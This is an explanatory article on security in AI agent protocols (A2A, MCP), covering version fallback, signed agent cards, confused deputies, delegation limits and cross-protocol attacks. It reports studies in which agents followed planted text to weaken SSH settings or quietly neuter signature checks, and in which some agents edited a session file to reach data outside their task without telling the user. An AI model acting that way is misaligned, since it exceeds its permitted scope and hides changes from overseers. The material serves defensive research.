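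The A2A Protocol specification advises clients that need the latest features to request a specific version and avoid automatic fallback. The stated reason is that they could silently lose functionality, not that they could lose security. The specification does recommend that a client that can't use one listed message format fall back to another. The client should lose nothing by switching, because every format must offer the same functions and login methods. Ghumare explains that the client stops if it can't use any of the interfaces on the card.

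*The A2A 1.0 Milestone*, a walkthrough on Google's developer forum, tested these rules with the official Python SDK. It paired a 0.3 client and a 1.0 client with three servers: one for 0.3, one for 1.0, and one for both. Five of the six pairs worked. The 0.3 client failed with the 1.0-only server because it couldn't read the new card format, so it never sent a request.

A server's operator had to turn on support for 0.3 in two places, while the 1.0 client connected to the 0.3 server without any special setting. A developer who wants to follow the advice against automatic fallback therefore can't rely on this kit's defaults. However, none of the five connections was a downgrade. The 1.0 client used 0.3 only when the server had nothing newer, and it chose 1.0 when the server offered both. Each client sent one short question and the agent returned a fixed greeting, so the test doesn't show what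 happens to signatures or spending limits.

MCP has a harder problem because its July 2026 revision removed the opening handshake. A client that supports both generations has to work out which one a server uses, so it tries the new one first. Model Context Protocol's page on versions lists the errors that identify a new-generation server. If the client receives one of these, it stays with the new generation and picks another version from the server's list. Over HTTP, it returns to the old handshake if the server refuses the request with any other error. If the server runs as a program on the same computer, the client also falls back when its first query gets no answer.

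Over HTTP, an MCP client falls back to an older version only when the server sends a refusal. It treats silence as a reason to fall back only with local programs, where messages don't cross anyone else's network. This is more careful than what browsers did before the POODLE attack, when a failed connection was enough to make them try an older version.

| Situation | A2A 1.0 | MCP, July 2026 revision |
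|---|---|---|
| A request states no version | The server assumes version 0.3 | The server returns an error, unless the request is an old-style handshake that it accepts |
| The server does not support the stated version | The server returns an error | The server returns an error listing its versions, and the client picks one or tells the user |
| The server supports only an older generation | A client that supports both can use the older one | A client that supports both returns to the old handshake |
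| One side lacks an optional extension | The agents carry on without it, unless the card marks it as required | The other side uses the core protocol or refuses the request |

A2A also forbids a remote agent from substituting an older version of an extension when it lacks the version the client asked for. The agent should instead ignore the extension, or return an error if its card marks the extension as required. This prevents the agent from applying older rules without the client's knowledge. But if both agents support an older version and the client doesn't ask for that one too, they can end up not using the extension.

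In A2A, only the remote agent's card can mark an extension as required, so a client that depends on an extension has to check the card for it and use another agent if it is missing. In MCP, whichever side supports an extension can decide whether to require it, and the protocol recommends that each extension document its own fallback behaviour. An engineer therefore has to read the extension's documentation as well as the core protocol to learn what happens when a protection is missing.

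### What an older version lacks

These rules exist because different companies run the agents and upgrade them at different times. Version 1.0 of A2A moved the agent's web address to another part of the card, which locked out every client that read it from the old place. Copies of cards also go out of date. Google's Gemini Enterprise platform stores its own copy when a company registers an agent, so a company that adds a protocol version has to update that copy too. If agents accepted no older versions, each upgrade would cut off partners still using the old one.

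In A2A, the main security difference between versions 0.3 and 1.0 is in how agents sign their cards. According to Ghumare, version 0.3 introduced the signature field, and version 1.0 specified exactly how to produce and check signatures. Two companies using 0.3 could both support signatures but compute them differently. If a client has verified a signed 1.0 card, that check still holds when it then uses the server's 0.3 interface. If the server publishes only a 0.3 card, the client has less evidence that the card is authentic.

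The differences are larger in MCP. Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri, in *The New MCP Specification*, reviewed the July 2026 revision shortly before its release for Akamai, a company that sells web security. They identified three improvements over earlier versions:

- The protocol no longer uses session identifiers, which a thief could use to impersonate a logged-in user.
- Servers have much less freedom to send users prompts that nobody asked for.
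- Stricter login rules exclude some older ways of obtaining credentials and make stolen ones harder to use.

The Akamai review does not discuss fallback, but it indicates that returning to the old handshake again exposes a client to a session identifier and unexpected prompts from the server. How much the login rules weaken depends on which older revision the two sides agree on.

However, the new revision also creates risks. Servers no longer keep sessions, so they give the client a record of unfinished work and must check it when the client returns it. Zavodchik and colleagues warn that without careful checks, one client could take over another's work. They also point out that the metadata in each request is unsigned, so a server that based permissions on it would let clients choose their own permissions. The revision tells developers to verify the returned records but doesn't specify how.

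Ranking MCP's versions by strength is therefore harder than ranking SSL 3.0 below TLS 1.2. A well-built server using MCP's old handshake may be safer than a carelessly built one using the new revision.

### Expert ratings of the risk

*Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, February 2026) compares MCP, A2A, the Agent Network Protocol and Agora, whose agents share documents that define how they will communicate. The paper rates twelve risks, including the lack of a safeguard against a protocol's return to an older, vulnerable version. It scores the likelihood and impact of each risk from 1 to 3 and multiplies the two, counting 3 or 4 as medium and 6 or 9 as high.

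The researchers rated all four protocols medium to high risk during updates and maintenance, with MCP and Agora at the high end. In Agora, agents can accept outdated documents, and no central body withdraws them. The Agent Network Protocol provides version hints but makes enforcement optional. A2A's compatibility with older versions could bring back old errors, though the researchers expected its login system to contain the damage.

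These ratings are expert judgements based on design documents, because too few systems had been publicly deployed to provide incident data. The paper's only experiment tested whether an MCP client might run a tool from the wrong provider, which is a different risk. The ratings also predate version 1.0 of A2A and the new MCP revision.

The paper also uses "downgrade" more broadly than TLS research does. The main MCP risk it describes is that someone could reinstall old server software with known flaws. Better negotiation rules would not help, because such a server would be dangerous even if it and its client correctly agreed on the newest protocol version they shared. Operators instead need to control which software they install.

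### How far the TLS comparison holds

In most of the TLS attacks, someone on the network rewrote messages before encryption had begun. A2A requires encrypted connections in production, so TLS already protects its cards, version headers and errors in transit. If the traveller's agent checks the hotel's certificate, a stranger on the café's Wi-Fi can't remove version 1.0 from the hotel's card or change the header on a request, and can do little more than block the connection. A2A recommends this check but does not require it.

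That leaves the other agent and any intermediary between the two, such as a company gateway that inspects and forwards traffic or an agent in the middle of a delegation chain. *A2ABreak* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) studies these parties. It excludes network attackers and assumes an attacker who logs in properly, obeys every rule in A2A 1.0 and turns on every optional safeguard, including signed cards.

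They used language models, with human checks, to convert the specification into a formal model with 37 states and 76 transitions. They searched the model for sequences of permitted steps that defeat one of the protocol's own security goals, and found eleven. In one, an agent advertises skills it lacks, receives confidential data and returns invented results without causing a protocol error. The other findings they emphasize concern access to another client's conversation and the loss of identity along a chain of agents, rather than fallback to older versions.

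Their work also shows the risk of inferring attacks from a quick reading of the rules. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the specification without the formal model, it proposed nine attacks over two runs. All nine failed because each broke a rule Claude had overlooked.

A transcript check like the one in TLS would not expose an agent that lies about itself. If the hotel's agent falsely claims to lack a protection, both sides record the same false claim, so the check passes. The traveller's agent can only treat the claim sceptically and decide whether the task is safe without the protection.

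A transcript check, in which the two agents compare records of the whole exchange, could help against an intermediary. TLS protects each connection separately, so a gateway that ends one connection and opens another can alter the messages it relays. Neither A2A nor MCP requires this check. MCP requests sent over HTTP also state the version in both a header and the body. Zavodchik and colleagues warn that when an MCP request's headers and body disagree, a gateway and a server can interpret the request differently, and a security check may miss something.

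A signed A2A card partly fills this gap. The signature covers the list of versions and features, so a client that verifies it would detect if a gateway had removed version 1.0. This resembles the signed downgrade marker in TLS 1.3. But signing and verifying are both optional in A2A, and the signature does not cover the version headers on later requests.

MCP clients should remember which generation of the protocol a server uses, and may keep this information across restarts. The purpose is to save time, and a client tests the server again if the remembered answer stops working. Browsers store a similar HTTPS-only policy for some websites, but they follow it until it expires, even if that means failing to connect. An MCP client that needs the new generation has to enforce that minimum itself, for example by not supporting the old handshake.

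### When a missing feature confers authority

Losing a feature gives an agent more authority only if the feature enforced a limit that nothing else enforces. Most features don't limit what an agent may do. If the hotel's agent lacks streaming, the traveller waits longer for updates, but the hotel can't do anything new. If the hotel agent's card has no signature, the traveller has weaker evidence about who wrote the card. That may lead the traveller to trust the wrong agent, but the task's permissions stay the same.

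Suppose an A2A extension expresses the traveller's €400 limit in a form that booking software must follow. The hotel's software is old and doesn't support the extension, so the limit arrives as a sentence in the message. The bank will still refuse a larger charge if the traveller's agent sent a payment permission that the bank caps at €400. But if the agent sent a full card number and relied on the extension, the hotel's software can charge more than the traveller allowed. The outcome is the same whether the software lacks the extension or its operator has switched it off.

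Encryption is a less obvious case. A weaker method doesn't permit the other agent to do anything new, but it may let an eavesdropper read the conversation. The harm again depends on what the client sends. If it sends a password or an access token, the eavesdropper can use whatever authority that credential carries.

### Agents persuaded to choose a weaker setting

A web browser follows fixed rules about which protections it will accept. An agent built on a language model can also rewrite such rules, for example when it maintains a server's settings, and the text it reads can influence what it writes. Han (2026) tested this in *Nothing Breaks* with SSH settings that included a quantum-resistant key exchange.

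In the main test, the agent worked on a simplified simulation of these settings and read a document containing a short compatibility note. The note resembled ordinary engineering advice and gave a practical reason to prefer the older kind of key exchange. With no defence in place, GPT-5.1 removed the quantum-resistant option in all 40 trials. It never did so in 40 trials with a neutral document of the same length and style. A fixed program scored each trial from the settings alone, not from the agent's account of what it had done.

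| Model and test | Defence | Removed the protection after reading the note | After a neutral document |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, simulated settings | None | 40 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| GPT-5.1, simulated settings | Detector for malicious text | 40 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| GPT-5.1, simulated settings | Written policy | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| GPT-5.1, real settings file | None | 20 of 20 | Not tested |
| GPT-5.1, real settings file | Written policy | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
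| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Detector for malicious text | 19 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | None | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

GPT-5.1 removed the protection in only 5 of 180 separate trials with neutral documents, which contained routine maintenance requests and no planted advice. This shows that it was responding to the advice, not damaging the settings by accident. The detector failed because the note didn't look like an attack. GPT-5.1 refused an openly hostile version of the request in all 20 trials. The written policy worked without stopping the agent from making legitimate changes to the same setting, but it covered only the harms listed in it. When Han tested a harm that the policy left out, concerning how long keys stay in use, the agent caused it in 23 of 40 trials.

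A second experiment showed that Claude Sonnet 5 is not immune, although it looks so in the table. The agent maintained a script that checks a piece of software's signature before installing it, and the project's documentation gave a reason to do without the check. GPT-5.1 made the check ineffective in 39 of 40 trials, which covered two different reasons. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in all 20 trials. GPT-5.1 never did so in 20 trials with neutral documentation, or in 20 trials where the process really was failing and the agent had to fix it.

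This second result is more relevant to authority, because the signature check decided which software the computer would install. With one of the two reasons, GPT-5.1 left the check in the script but ignored its result. A reviewer who searched the script for the check would have found it and might have assumed it still worked.

Neither experiment involved two agents negotiating, and the researchers planted the text in both, but agents do receive similar text from one another. Han also put the compatibility note in the description of an MCP tool and in the guidance that an MCP server can offer to language models. GPT-5.1 removed the protection in all 40 trials for each placement. The guidance had an effect only when the client's software passed it to the model, and OpenAI's agent software did not pass it on. Han tested the November 2025 version of MCP, but the current version also lets a server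 include such guidance in the message that declares its capabilities, so the same message can contain arguments about which ones to use.

A weaker setting of this kind is easy to miss because the server still starts, passes its tests and accepts connections. Checking with a single client can also miss it. Han examined thirteen released SSH programs and found that they supported different families of quantum-resistant methods. When the server dropped one family, the newest OpenSSH client stayed protected by using the other, but some other clients lost their protection. Han therefore built a program that tries several kinds of client before and after a change and compares the results. It classified all 18 test configurations as expected, in a median of 5.4 seconds, but Han could not collect enough real changes to estimate its false alarm rate.

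Han does not say how common such changes are in practice. Of 9,659 release files that agents had edited, only 23 mentioned a signature check, and all 23 still had it. Twenty-three files are too few to tell whether the behaviour is rare. Agents may also drop a protection when nobody has argued against it. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *The Detour Is the Danger* that when the tool for a required safety step fails, agents sometimes skip the step and finish the task.

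## How an accepted claim turns into authority

A claim on an agent card has no effect until another component acts on it. The hotel's agent might falsely advertise free cancellation, or falsely say it lacks an extension that enforces spending limits. The traveller's agent might then send it a card number, a database might answer its request, or a payment service might accept its account of what the traveller allowed. A developer can look for each of these decisions in a system and check what each one relies on.

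### Sharing data and credentials with the chosen agent

An accepted claim turns into authority most directly through the host agent, which decides which agent gets the work and what to send with it. A description of skills is relevant mainly to the first decision. But when one language model makes both decisions after reading the same card, a persuasive description can also affect the second.

How much authority the chosen agent receives also depends on the software's defaults. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) examined three popular frameworks for building agents by running LangGraph and inspecting the code of CrewAI and AutoGen. They also read the July 2026 authorization rules in the MCP specification. By default, none of the frameworks limits the authority an agent passes on, so developers have to add limits themselves. MCP ties each access token to a particular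 server, so a token for the hotel's room search won't work elsewhere, but MCP does not require an agent to pass on less authority than it holds.

Dantuluri and Sundi also simulated 2,000 delegations in a system with 8,100 possible actions. When agents passed along one broad credential, a compromised sub-agent could take all 8,100 actions. When each credential covered only the delegated task, the sub-agent could take 1.5 on average. The size of the gap follows from the set-up, since the broad credential allowed every action by definition. Both researchers also work for VotalAI, which sells access controls for agents. Still, the simulation illustrates how the possible harm from a broad credential grows with every tool the company adds, while the harm from a narrow one depends on the size of the task.

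### The confused deputy

An agent can also benefit from authority it never receives by asking a more privileged agent to act for it. Security researchers call the privileged party a confused deputy, after a 1988 article, *The Confused Deputy*, in which Hardy tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's compiler kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operators gave it permission to write files there. The same directory held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, the operating system let it overwrite the file, and Tymshare lost its billing information.

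Every component had followed its rules. The compiler had authority from the operators to write the statistics and from the user to write the output, but it had no way to state which authority it was using. Hardy explains that checking file names would not have helped, because the compiler would have needed a list of every sensitive file, and some users had good reasons to write to that directory. Tymshare then gave programs a way to choose between two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

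Hardy's remedy was a capability in the security engineering sense, a token that both identifies a file and permits its holder to use it. Users would give the compiler a token for the output file instead of typing its name. A user without access to the billing file would have no token for it.

The hotel's booking agent is in much the same position as the compiler. It has the traveller's permission to take a payment and the hotel's permission to read the reservation database. If a visiting agent asks it about other guests, the database will return their records if it checks only that the request came from the hotel's agent. A token that also names the person behind the request would let the database distinguish such requests from the hotel's own. Guardrails on a model's inputs and outputs are a weaker remedy, since relayed requests for internal resources often got past the commercial guardrail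 in the A2ASecBench tests.

### The subset rule

Authority can also grow as agents pass it along. The usual rule against this is that an agent may delegate only authority it holds itself. If X is the set of things one agent may do for the traveller, and Y is the set it delegates to the next agent, then Y must be a subset of X (Y ⊆ X).

Suppose the traveller's agent (H) delegates the booking to the hotel's agent (B), which delegates the payment to a payment agent (P).

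| Agent | Chain that obeys the rule | Chain that breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Traveller's agent, H | {read calendar, share name, share dates, pay up to €400} | {read calendar, share name, share dates, pay up to €400} |
| Hotel's agent, B | {share name, share dates, pay up to €400} | {share name, share dates, pay up to €400} |
| Payment agent, P | {pay up to €400} | {pay up to €400, read calendar} |

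In the first chain, P ⊆ B ⊆ H. In the second, the payment agent may read the traveller's calendar but the hotel's agent may not, so P is not a subset of B, though it is still a subset of H. Checking P only against the traveller's original grant would miss this violation, so each set has to be compared with the one directly above it. Amounts work the same way, since permission to pay up to €400 includes permission to pay €300 but not €4,000.

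The hotel's agent cannot grant access to a calendar just by writing "read calendar" in a message. The false claim turns into authority if the calendar service accepts the hotel agent's word that the payment agent may look. Access is also possible if the traveller's agent handed over a credential that opened both the calendar and the payment account, but in that case any agent that won the job would already have had the authority.

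*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) applies the rule separately to the purpose of the work, the kinds of data, the operations and the destinations. The number of further delegations allowed must also fall at each step. In the paper's example, one agent summarizes a confidential contract and is allowed to send text to the user or to an internal destination. It gives a formatting agent permission to change the text and send it to the user only. If the summarizing agent tries to add an outside web address to that permission, the software refuses the delegation before the formatting agent starts. Cancelling a permission also cancels every permission derived from it, so an agent waiting in a queue cannot later continue a cancelled task.

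Applying the rule requires a way to tell which of two permissions is smaller, and *Overlaying Governance* (2026) notes that this depends on the field. €300 is less than €400, but whether "manage a booking" includes "cancel a booking" depends on how the hotel defines those terms.

An agent can also obey the rule and pass on far too much authority. Every set is a subset of itself, so the traveller's agent could give the hotel all four of its permissions. *CAPMAS* (2026) makes this point about macaroons, a type of token whose holders can remove authority but never add it. Such tokens stop authority from growing, but they cannot determine how much authority a request in ordinary language calls for.

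The rule also doesn't cover totals. If the traveller's agent let each of two hotels charge up to €400, both permissions would be subsets of its own, but the hotels could together charge €800. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) therefore tracks budgets and earlier actions over a whole session instead of judging each request alone.

The subset rule would not have protected Tymshare's billing file either, because the operators had properly given the compiler its permission. The rule limits the authority an agent passes on, but a confused deputy misuses its own authority without passing any on. Support for narrowing authority at every step is also fairly new among agent developers. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes it as a design intuition shared by a few early sources, not a settled consensus.

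### AgentRFC's test of five protocols

In March 2026, Zheng and Zhang's *AgentRFC* checked whether five agent protocols enforce the subset rule and ten other principles. The protocols were MCP, A2A, ANP, the Agent Communication Protocol, and the Agent Client Protocol, which connects code editors to coding agents.

| Principle | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Identity verifiability | Every agent proves who it is |
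| Capability attestation | Cryptography ties each list of capabilities to the agent that declared it |
| Delegation monotonicity | An agent delegates only a subset of its own capabilities |
| Prompt integrity | Text from tools or other agents cannot change an agent's controlling instructions |
| Consent explicitness | The user approves sensitive operations before they happen |
| Audit completeness | Every operation leaves a record |
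| Fail-secure defaults | Errors lead to the most restrictive behaviour |
| Credential and registry integrity | Credentials stop working when a session closes |
| Wire format integrity | Every message has a defined structure |
| Session lifecycle | The rules cover every state a session can reach |
| Composition safety | Security properties survive when a system combines protocols |

Attestation here means only proof of who made a claim, as with a signed agent card.

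The researchers extracted each protocol's rules from its documents (for MCP, 37 clauses from eight documents) and rewrote them in TLA+, a formal language that describes a system as states and the steps between them. Each step belonged to the protocol, the environment (a credential expiring, for example) or an attacker. The attacker could plant instructions in a tool's output, inflate a list of capabilities, or delegate more authority than it had received. A program called a model checker then explored every state a small version of the system could reach. Whenever a state broke a principle, the program returned the sequence of steps that led there.

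The search found 33 violations in the specifications. The failure rate is 60% if Zheng and Zhang tested all 55 combinations of five protocols and eleven principles. It may be higher, because they write that the Agent Communication Protocol failed four of the seven principles they checked for it. Encryption in transit, which the protocols take from TLS, was the only layer that every protocol they compared specified completely.

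#### Breaking a rule and lacking one

Many of these violations do not break any rule of the protocol concerned. A2A, for example, has no rule about how much authority an agent may delegate, so A2A software that lets an agent delegate too much complies fully with the specification, even though it lacks a property that Zheng and Zhang consider desirable. The official MCP software kit, however, did break a rule of its own specification. It did not remove harmful content from tool outputs, although the MCP documents in the study stated that servers "MUST sanitize tool outputs".

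Zheng and Zhang also label two cases in between. MCP only recommended that credentials expire, so a server whose credentials never expire does not break a requirement. ANP describes the end of a session so vaguely that they could not always tell what it requires. A developer can report the missing sanitization as a bug, but they suggest framing A2A's missing delegation rule as a feature request. The preprint does not break down the 33 violations by kind, so the total should not be read as a count of bugs.

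The checker was nearly certain to find a delegation violation in A2A, because the model included an attacker who delegates too much and a specification with no rule against it. The formal version of the rule also seems stricter than the one in the hotel example, because it compares each delegation with the capabilities an agent had originally. Read literally, it would stop the hotel's agent from passing the €400 payment permission to its payment agent, since that permission came from the traveller.

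The models contained only two or three agents and two capabilities. The sequences of steps that broke rules in these models can also occur among more agents, but the rules that held may fail in larger systems. People also had to interpret the rules before the checker could use them, so some violations could come from a misreading.

Zheng and Zhang then ran 42 tests on working software for two of the protocols. They withheld the specific findings so that developers could fix the problems before publication, so readers cannot judge from the preprint how serious the flaws are in practice. The preprint also predates MCP's July 2026 revision, which removed sessions, so a principle about credentials ending with the session no longer applies in the same form. The revision has not clearly closed the other gaps. In the opinion piece *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*,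 Kale (2026), an engineer who builds agent systems, argues that the revision moves the job of enforcing security from the protocol to developers and their servers.

### Bridges between protocols

Where a system uses both MCP and A2A, software between them may turn the output of one into a request in the other. Zheng and Zhang built five models of such combinations and checked 21 security properties. Twenty failed, and the one that held concerned the separation of domains when organizations delegate to one another.

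In one pattern, a protocol requires the user's consent for a sensitive operation, but the bridge routes the request through a second protocol that has no consent step, so the operation goes ahead without anyone's approval. The researchers classify this as a confused deputy. All five properties failed when one tool server passed requests to another, which they call the most widely deployed combination. Because the client trusts the first server, it ends up trusting the second without checking it.

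None of the protocols has security rules for bridges, and the protocols on either side of a bridge don't record what it does. The models therefore had no rule that could stop the attacker, which largely explains why almost everything failed. The result shows that a developer can follow both specifications and still build an unsafe bridge. But developers can add the missing checks, so it does not show that 20 out of 21 bridges are unsafe.

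#### Protocol pivoting

The independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin studies the same weakness in his preprint *Protocol Pivoting* (2026). He calls protocol pivoting a new class of attack, in which someone gains influence through one protocol and uses the trust between protocols to reach abilities that only another one offers. The preprint presents three scenarios: an attacker moves from tools to other agents, an attacker moves from an impersonated agent to tools, and text from one protocol changes an agent's behaviour in another.

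Syed (2026) gives a short general account of this process in *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems*, a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops most internet standards. An agent reads a planted instruction and uses a tool on an internal service. It then delegates work to a second agent, which inherits the first agent's trust and uses its identity to deal with an outside service. The draft includes no test of the whole sequence and leaves it for further analysis.

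The idea drew press attention in October 2026 because of a related flaw. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, reports that five organizations had repaired MCP servers after hearing from Mohiuddin: Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, France's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang. The servers took a web address or path from an agent and sent a request to it without checking where it really led. Anyone who influenced the agent could therefore make the server contact internal systems. JPMorgan's server had two tools that fetched content, and only one checked the address against a list of approved sites.

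Mohiuddin had predicted in May that teams with no shared code would make this mistake independently, and five repairs in such different places support his prediction. They are weaker evidence for protocol pivoting, because each flaw involved only one protocol. In each case, an MCP server used its own network access to carry out someone else's request, which makes it a confused deputy.

The protocol pivoting sequence in the draft begins with a planted instruction, and an agent that ignored the instruction would never start it. The damage after that point depends on how much authority the second agent inherits, which better resistance in the first agent would not change. The objection that protocol pivoting is just prompt injection with a new name therefore applies mainly to the first step. It fits the impersonation scenario less well, because that scenario begins with a false identity. Whether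 or not protocol pivoting is a new class of attack, the subset rule would limit the later steps if each handover passed on only what the task needed.

### Strict permission checks at the resource

Agents' claims about themselves may not matter if the resource they want to use, such as a database, a file store or a payment account, checks every request itself. For example, a bank's €400 cap on a payment applies whatever is in the hotel's agent card.

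Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of protection on a commercial hotel management system in *The Stochastic Deputy*. Three of the four researchers work for the company that runs the system. The title refers to a confused deputy that is a language model, so its choices can vary even when its input is the same. Because it can also mistake data for instructions, the researchers argue that security should not depend on its judgement.

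The experiment consisted of 373 trials with eight model configurations. An agent worked for a user who had access to three hotels but was dealing with only one. In the most informative trials, the user's request included a normal-sounding reason to fetch another hotel's figures for comparison. The researchers counted how often the other hotel's data came back under each of three designs.

| Design | Trials with the comparison request | Other hotel's data returned |
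|---|---|---|
| The agent names a hotel, and the server checks that the user has access to it | 41 | 26 |
| The same, with a written instruction never to fetch another hotel's data | 33 | 0 |
| The agent cannot name a hotel, and the server takes it from the session | 56 | 12 |

In the first design, agents asked for the other hotel's data in 26 trials, and the server supplied it every time. The permission check worked as its developers intended, since the user had access to all three hotels. It failed to protect the data because it tested only whether the hotel was one of the user's three, not whether the task concerned that hotel.

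The three versions of GPT-5.6 in the study refused to ask in all 15 of their trials, while every other model asked every time. When the researchers used a message styled as an order from the system, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro each obeyed it in all 18 of their trials under the first design, while Claude Opus 5 obeyed it in none of 13 and the GPT-5.6 models in none of 15. A company that relies on its model to refuse could therefore lose that protection by switching models.

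The written instruction never failed in testing, but only Claude and the GPT-5.6 models received it with the comparison request. The GPT-5.6 models had already refused without it, so the evidence that it works comes from Claude, which fetched the data in all 18 trials without the instruction and in none of the 18 with it.

In the third design, the server never accepted a call that named another hotel. The 12 failures happened because the test recorded the current hotel in an ordinary file. Agents that could run commands on the computer edited the file or wrote a new one, then called the tool again. Gemini did this in 11 of 13 trials and GPT-5.4 mini in one of 13, and none of these agents told the user. Claude could have done the same in its trials but never did.

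The live system carries the user's access rights in a digitally signed credential, which an agent cannot rewrite without the signing key. Baig and colleagues tried seven kinds of missing or altered credentials, and the live server rejected them all. They conclude that a system needs both an interface that gives the agent no way to ask for other data and credentials that the agent cannot forge. However, the signed credential lists every hotel the user may see, so it keeps an agent within the user's access but not necessarily within the current task.

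Other tests also support enforcing permissions outside the model. In *DelegateGuard*, one open model proposed the attacker's action in 42 of 45 cases and another in 44, and the permission software blocked every attempt. Muruaga reports that checks on delegated authority cut the rate of data theft in AgentDojo, a standard set of agent security tests, from 75–100% to zero. The checks also interfered with legitimate work, lowering the agents' measured usefulness by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in another.

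None of these experiments tested false claims about abilities or missing protections. But a server that never consults an agent card cannot be misled by one, so the results should carry over to such claims as long as permissions are fixed independently of them. This condition fails if the traveller's agent reads the hotel's card before deciding how much access to request from the bank, because the claim then influences the permission that the bank will enforce. Tran-Truong and colleagues avoid this by having separate software derive the first permission from the user's authorization, though they acknowledge that their system cannot repair a permission that was too broad from the start.

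Permission checks also cannot stop an agent from misusing access that the task requires. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that if a check ignores the content and quantity of the data an agent sends, it cannot prevent leaks to a permitted recipient that outsiders can observe. In a test over several turns of conversation, their system reduced the leakage rate from 0.84 to 0.20.

A spending cap has the same limitation. The hotel can still charge €400 for a room that turns out to have no free cancellation, and the bank will approve the payment because the traveller allowed it.

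## Identity and delegation between organizations

In the hotel system that Baig and colleagues tested, one company issued the users' credentials and ran the server that checked them. The traveller's agent and the Lisbon hotel's agent have no common owner. No administrator can switch off both, and no directory lists both. If the two sides later disagree about what the traveller allowed, each has only its own log. Each organization therefore has to decide whose statements about identity and permission it will accept.

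The traveller's agent needs to know who published the hotel's card. The hotel needs to know which running program is sending it a booking, and which person or company that program acts for. These are separate questions, because the hotel may recognise a well-known assistant program without knowing whose money it is spending.

Internet engineers are still working out how to distinguish a program from one running copy of it. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that engineers discussed how OAuth's identifiers for client software can blur the two at a November 2026 meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). The difference matters when an agent starts a second agent to do part of a task. Flanagan adds that a service can often confirm that an agent has permission without learning who granted it.

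### Who published the card

Version 1.0 of A2A specifies how to sign a card. A digital signature covers an exact sequence of characters, but two programs can write the same card with different spacing or field order. The publisher's software therefore first puts the card into a canonical form, a single agreed way of writing it. It leaves out the `signatures` field, drops most fields that have their default values, sorts the rest by name and removes unneeded spaces. It then writes a short header that names the signing algorithm and the key and may include a web address where clients can find the matching public key. Finally, it signs the header and the card together with its private key and puts the result in the `signatures` field.

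The client converts the card to the same canonical form, obtains the public key and checks the signature. If anyone has changed the hotel's address, skills or login requirements since the hotel signed the card, the check fails. A2A Protocol forbids clients to use expired or revoked keys, and it allows several signatures on one card so that publishers can replace their keys gradually.

A signature can tell the traveller's agent who the hotel is only if the agent got the hotel's key from a source it already trusts. An impostor can sign a false card with its own key and put that key's address in the header, and the signature will be mathematically valid. Lin (2026), in *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, therefore warns operators not to blindly follow a key address in an untrusted card. The client needs its own list of the publishers and keys it accepts, and a rule for what to do when it can't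 complete the check. A2A allows clients to keep such a list but doesn't supply one.

Signing agent cards and checking their signatures are both optional in A2A 1.0. In AG2, a framework for building agents, developers have to turn on each one separately, according to AG2's *Card Signing*, so a client may never check the signature on a signed card. Software between the publisher and the client can also invalidate a good signature. API7, which published Lin's article on its site, has a gateway for agent traffic that rewrote the addresses in cards but left the old signatures in place. A client that required valid signatures would have rejected those cards even though the agents were honest.

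A valid signature doesn't show that the card is accurate. Ghumare advises developers to verify the signature and then decide separately whether to give work to the organization that holds the key.

#### Comparison with website certificates

Website certificates handle the same problem with a list of trusted signers, called certificate authorities. An authority checks that an applicant controls a domain, then signs a statement that ties the domain to the applicant's public key. Browser and operating system makers decide which authorities to trust, so a traveller can safely connect to a hotel's site for the first time without choosing an authority. Agent cards have no equivalent shared list, so one host agent can accept a signed card that another rejects.

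A2A clients can also use website certificates. When the traveller's agent downloads a card directly from the hotel's domain and checks the domain's certificate, a signature on the card adds fairly little. The signature is useful when the card comes through a registry, a cache or a gateway, because the certificate then identifies only the intermediary. A client could combine the two methods by accepting a signing key only if it comes from the hotel's domain. It would then know that whoever controls the domain approved the card.

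### Which program is calling

Even a genuine agent card doesn't show that the program using it is the one the card's publisher intended. Red Hat's *Who's really calling?* (2026) compares agent cards to business cards, since anyone can print one that says "doctor". Red Hat's engineers address this with workload identity, in which the platform that runs a program gives it a cryptographic identity.

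Kagenti is open-source software for managing agents on Kubernetes, a system that many companies use to run their programs. When an agent starts, an identity service called SPIRE issues it a certificate that states which account it runs under. The agent's software signs its card with the matching key and attaches the certificate. Kagenti then checks that the certificate came from SPIRE and names the account approved to publish that card. If the check fails, Kagenti can isolate the agent from the network, or operators can have it only record a warning while they are introducing the system.

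Parts of the design were still only planned in May 2026, including detailed rules about which agents may call which others and the signing of cards when a company builds its software. Without signing, an intruder in the build process could put an altered card into a genuine program, and SPIRE would still confirm the program's identity. Red Hat says the work is still in development and doesn't promise to include it in a supported product.

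Kagenti can certify an agent's identity because it has access to the platform that runs the agent. The traveller's agent runs on another organization's platform, and the hotel has no reason to accept that platform's certificates unless the two organizations have agreed to trust each other's identity services. A hotel chain and a large booking company could make such an agreement, but a small hotel can't make one with every company that offers a personal agent.

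### For whom the agent acts

A hotel can know which program is making a booking without knowing whom the booking is for. The cloud data company Eon met this problem in its assistant, Buzz, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, an August 2026 account by Rachel Neriya Schifter. Buzz passes questions to about twenty specialist agents that run inside the same service. Other agents had to run separately, including one with credentials that Buzz shouldn't hold and any that Eon's customers might build. Eon could have written its own connections to the agents it controls, but not to customers' agents that it would never see, so it chose A2A.

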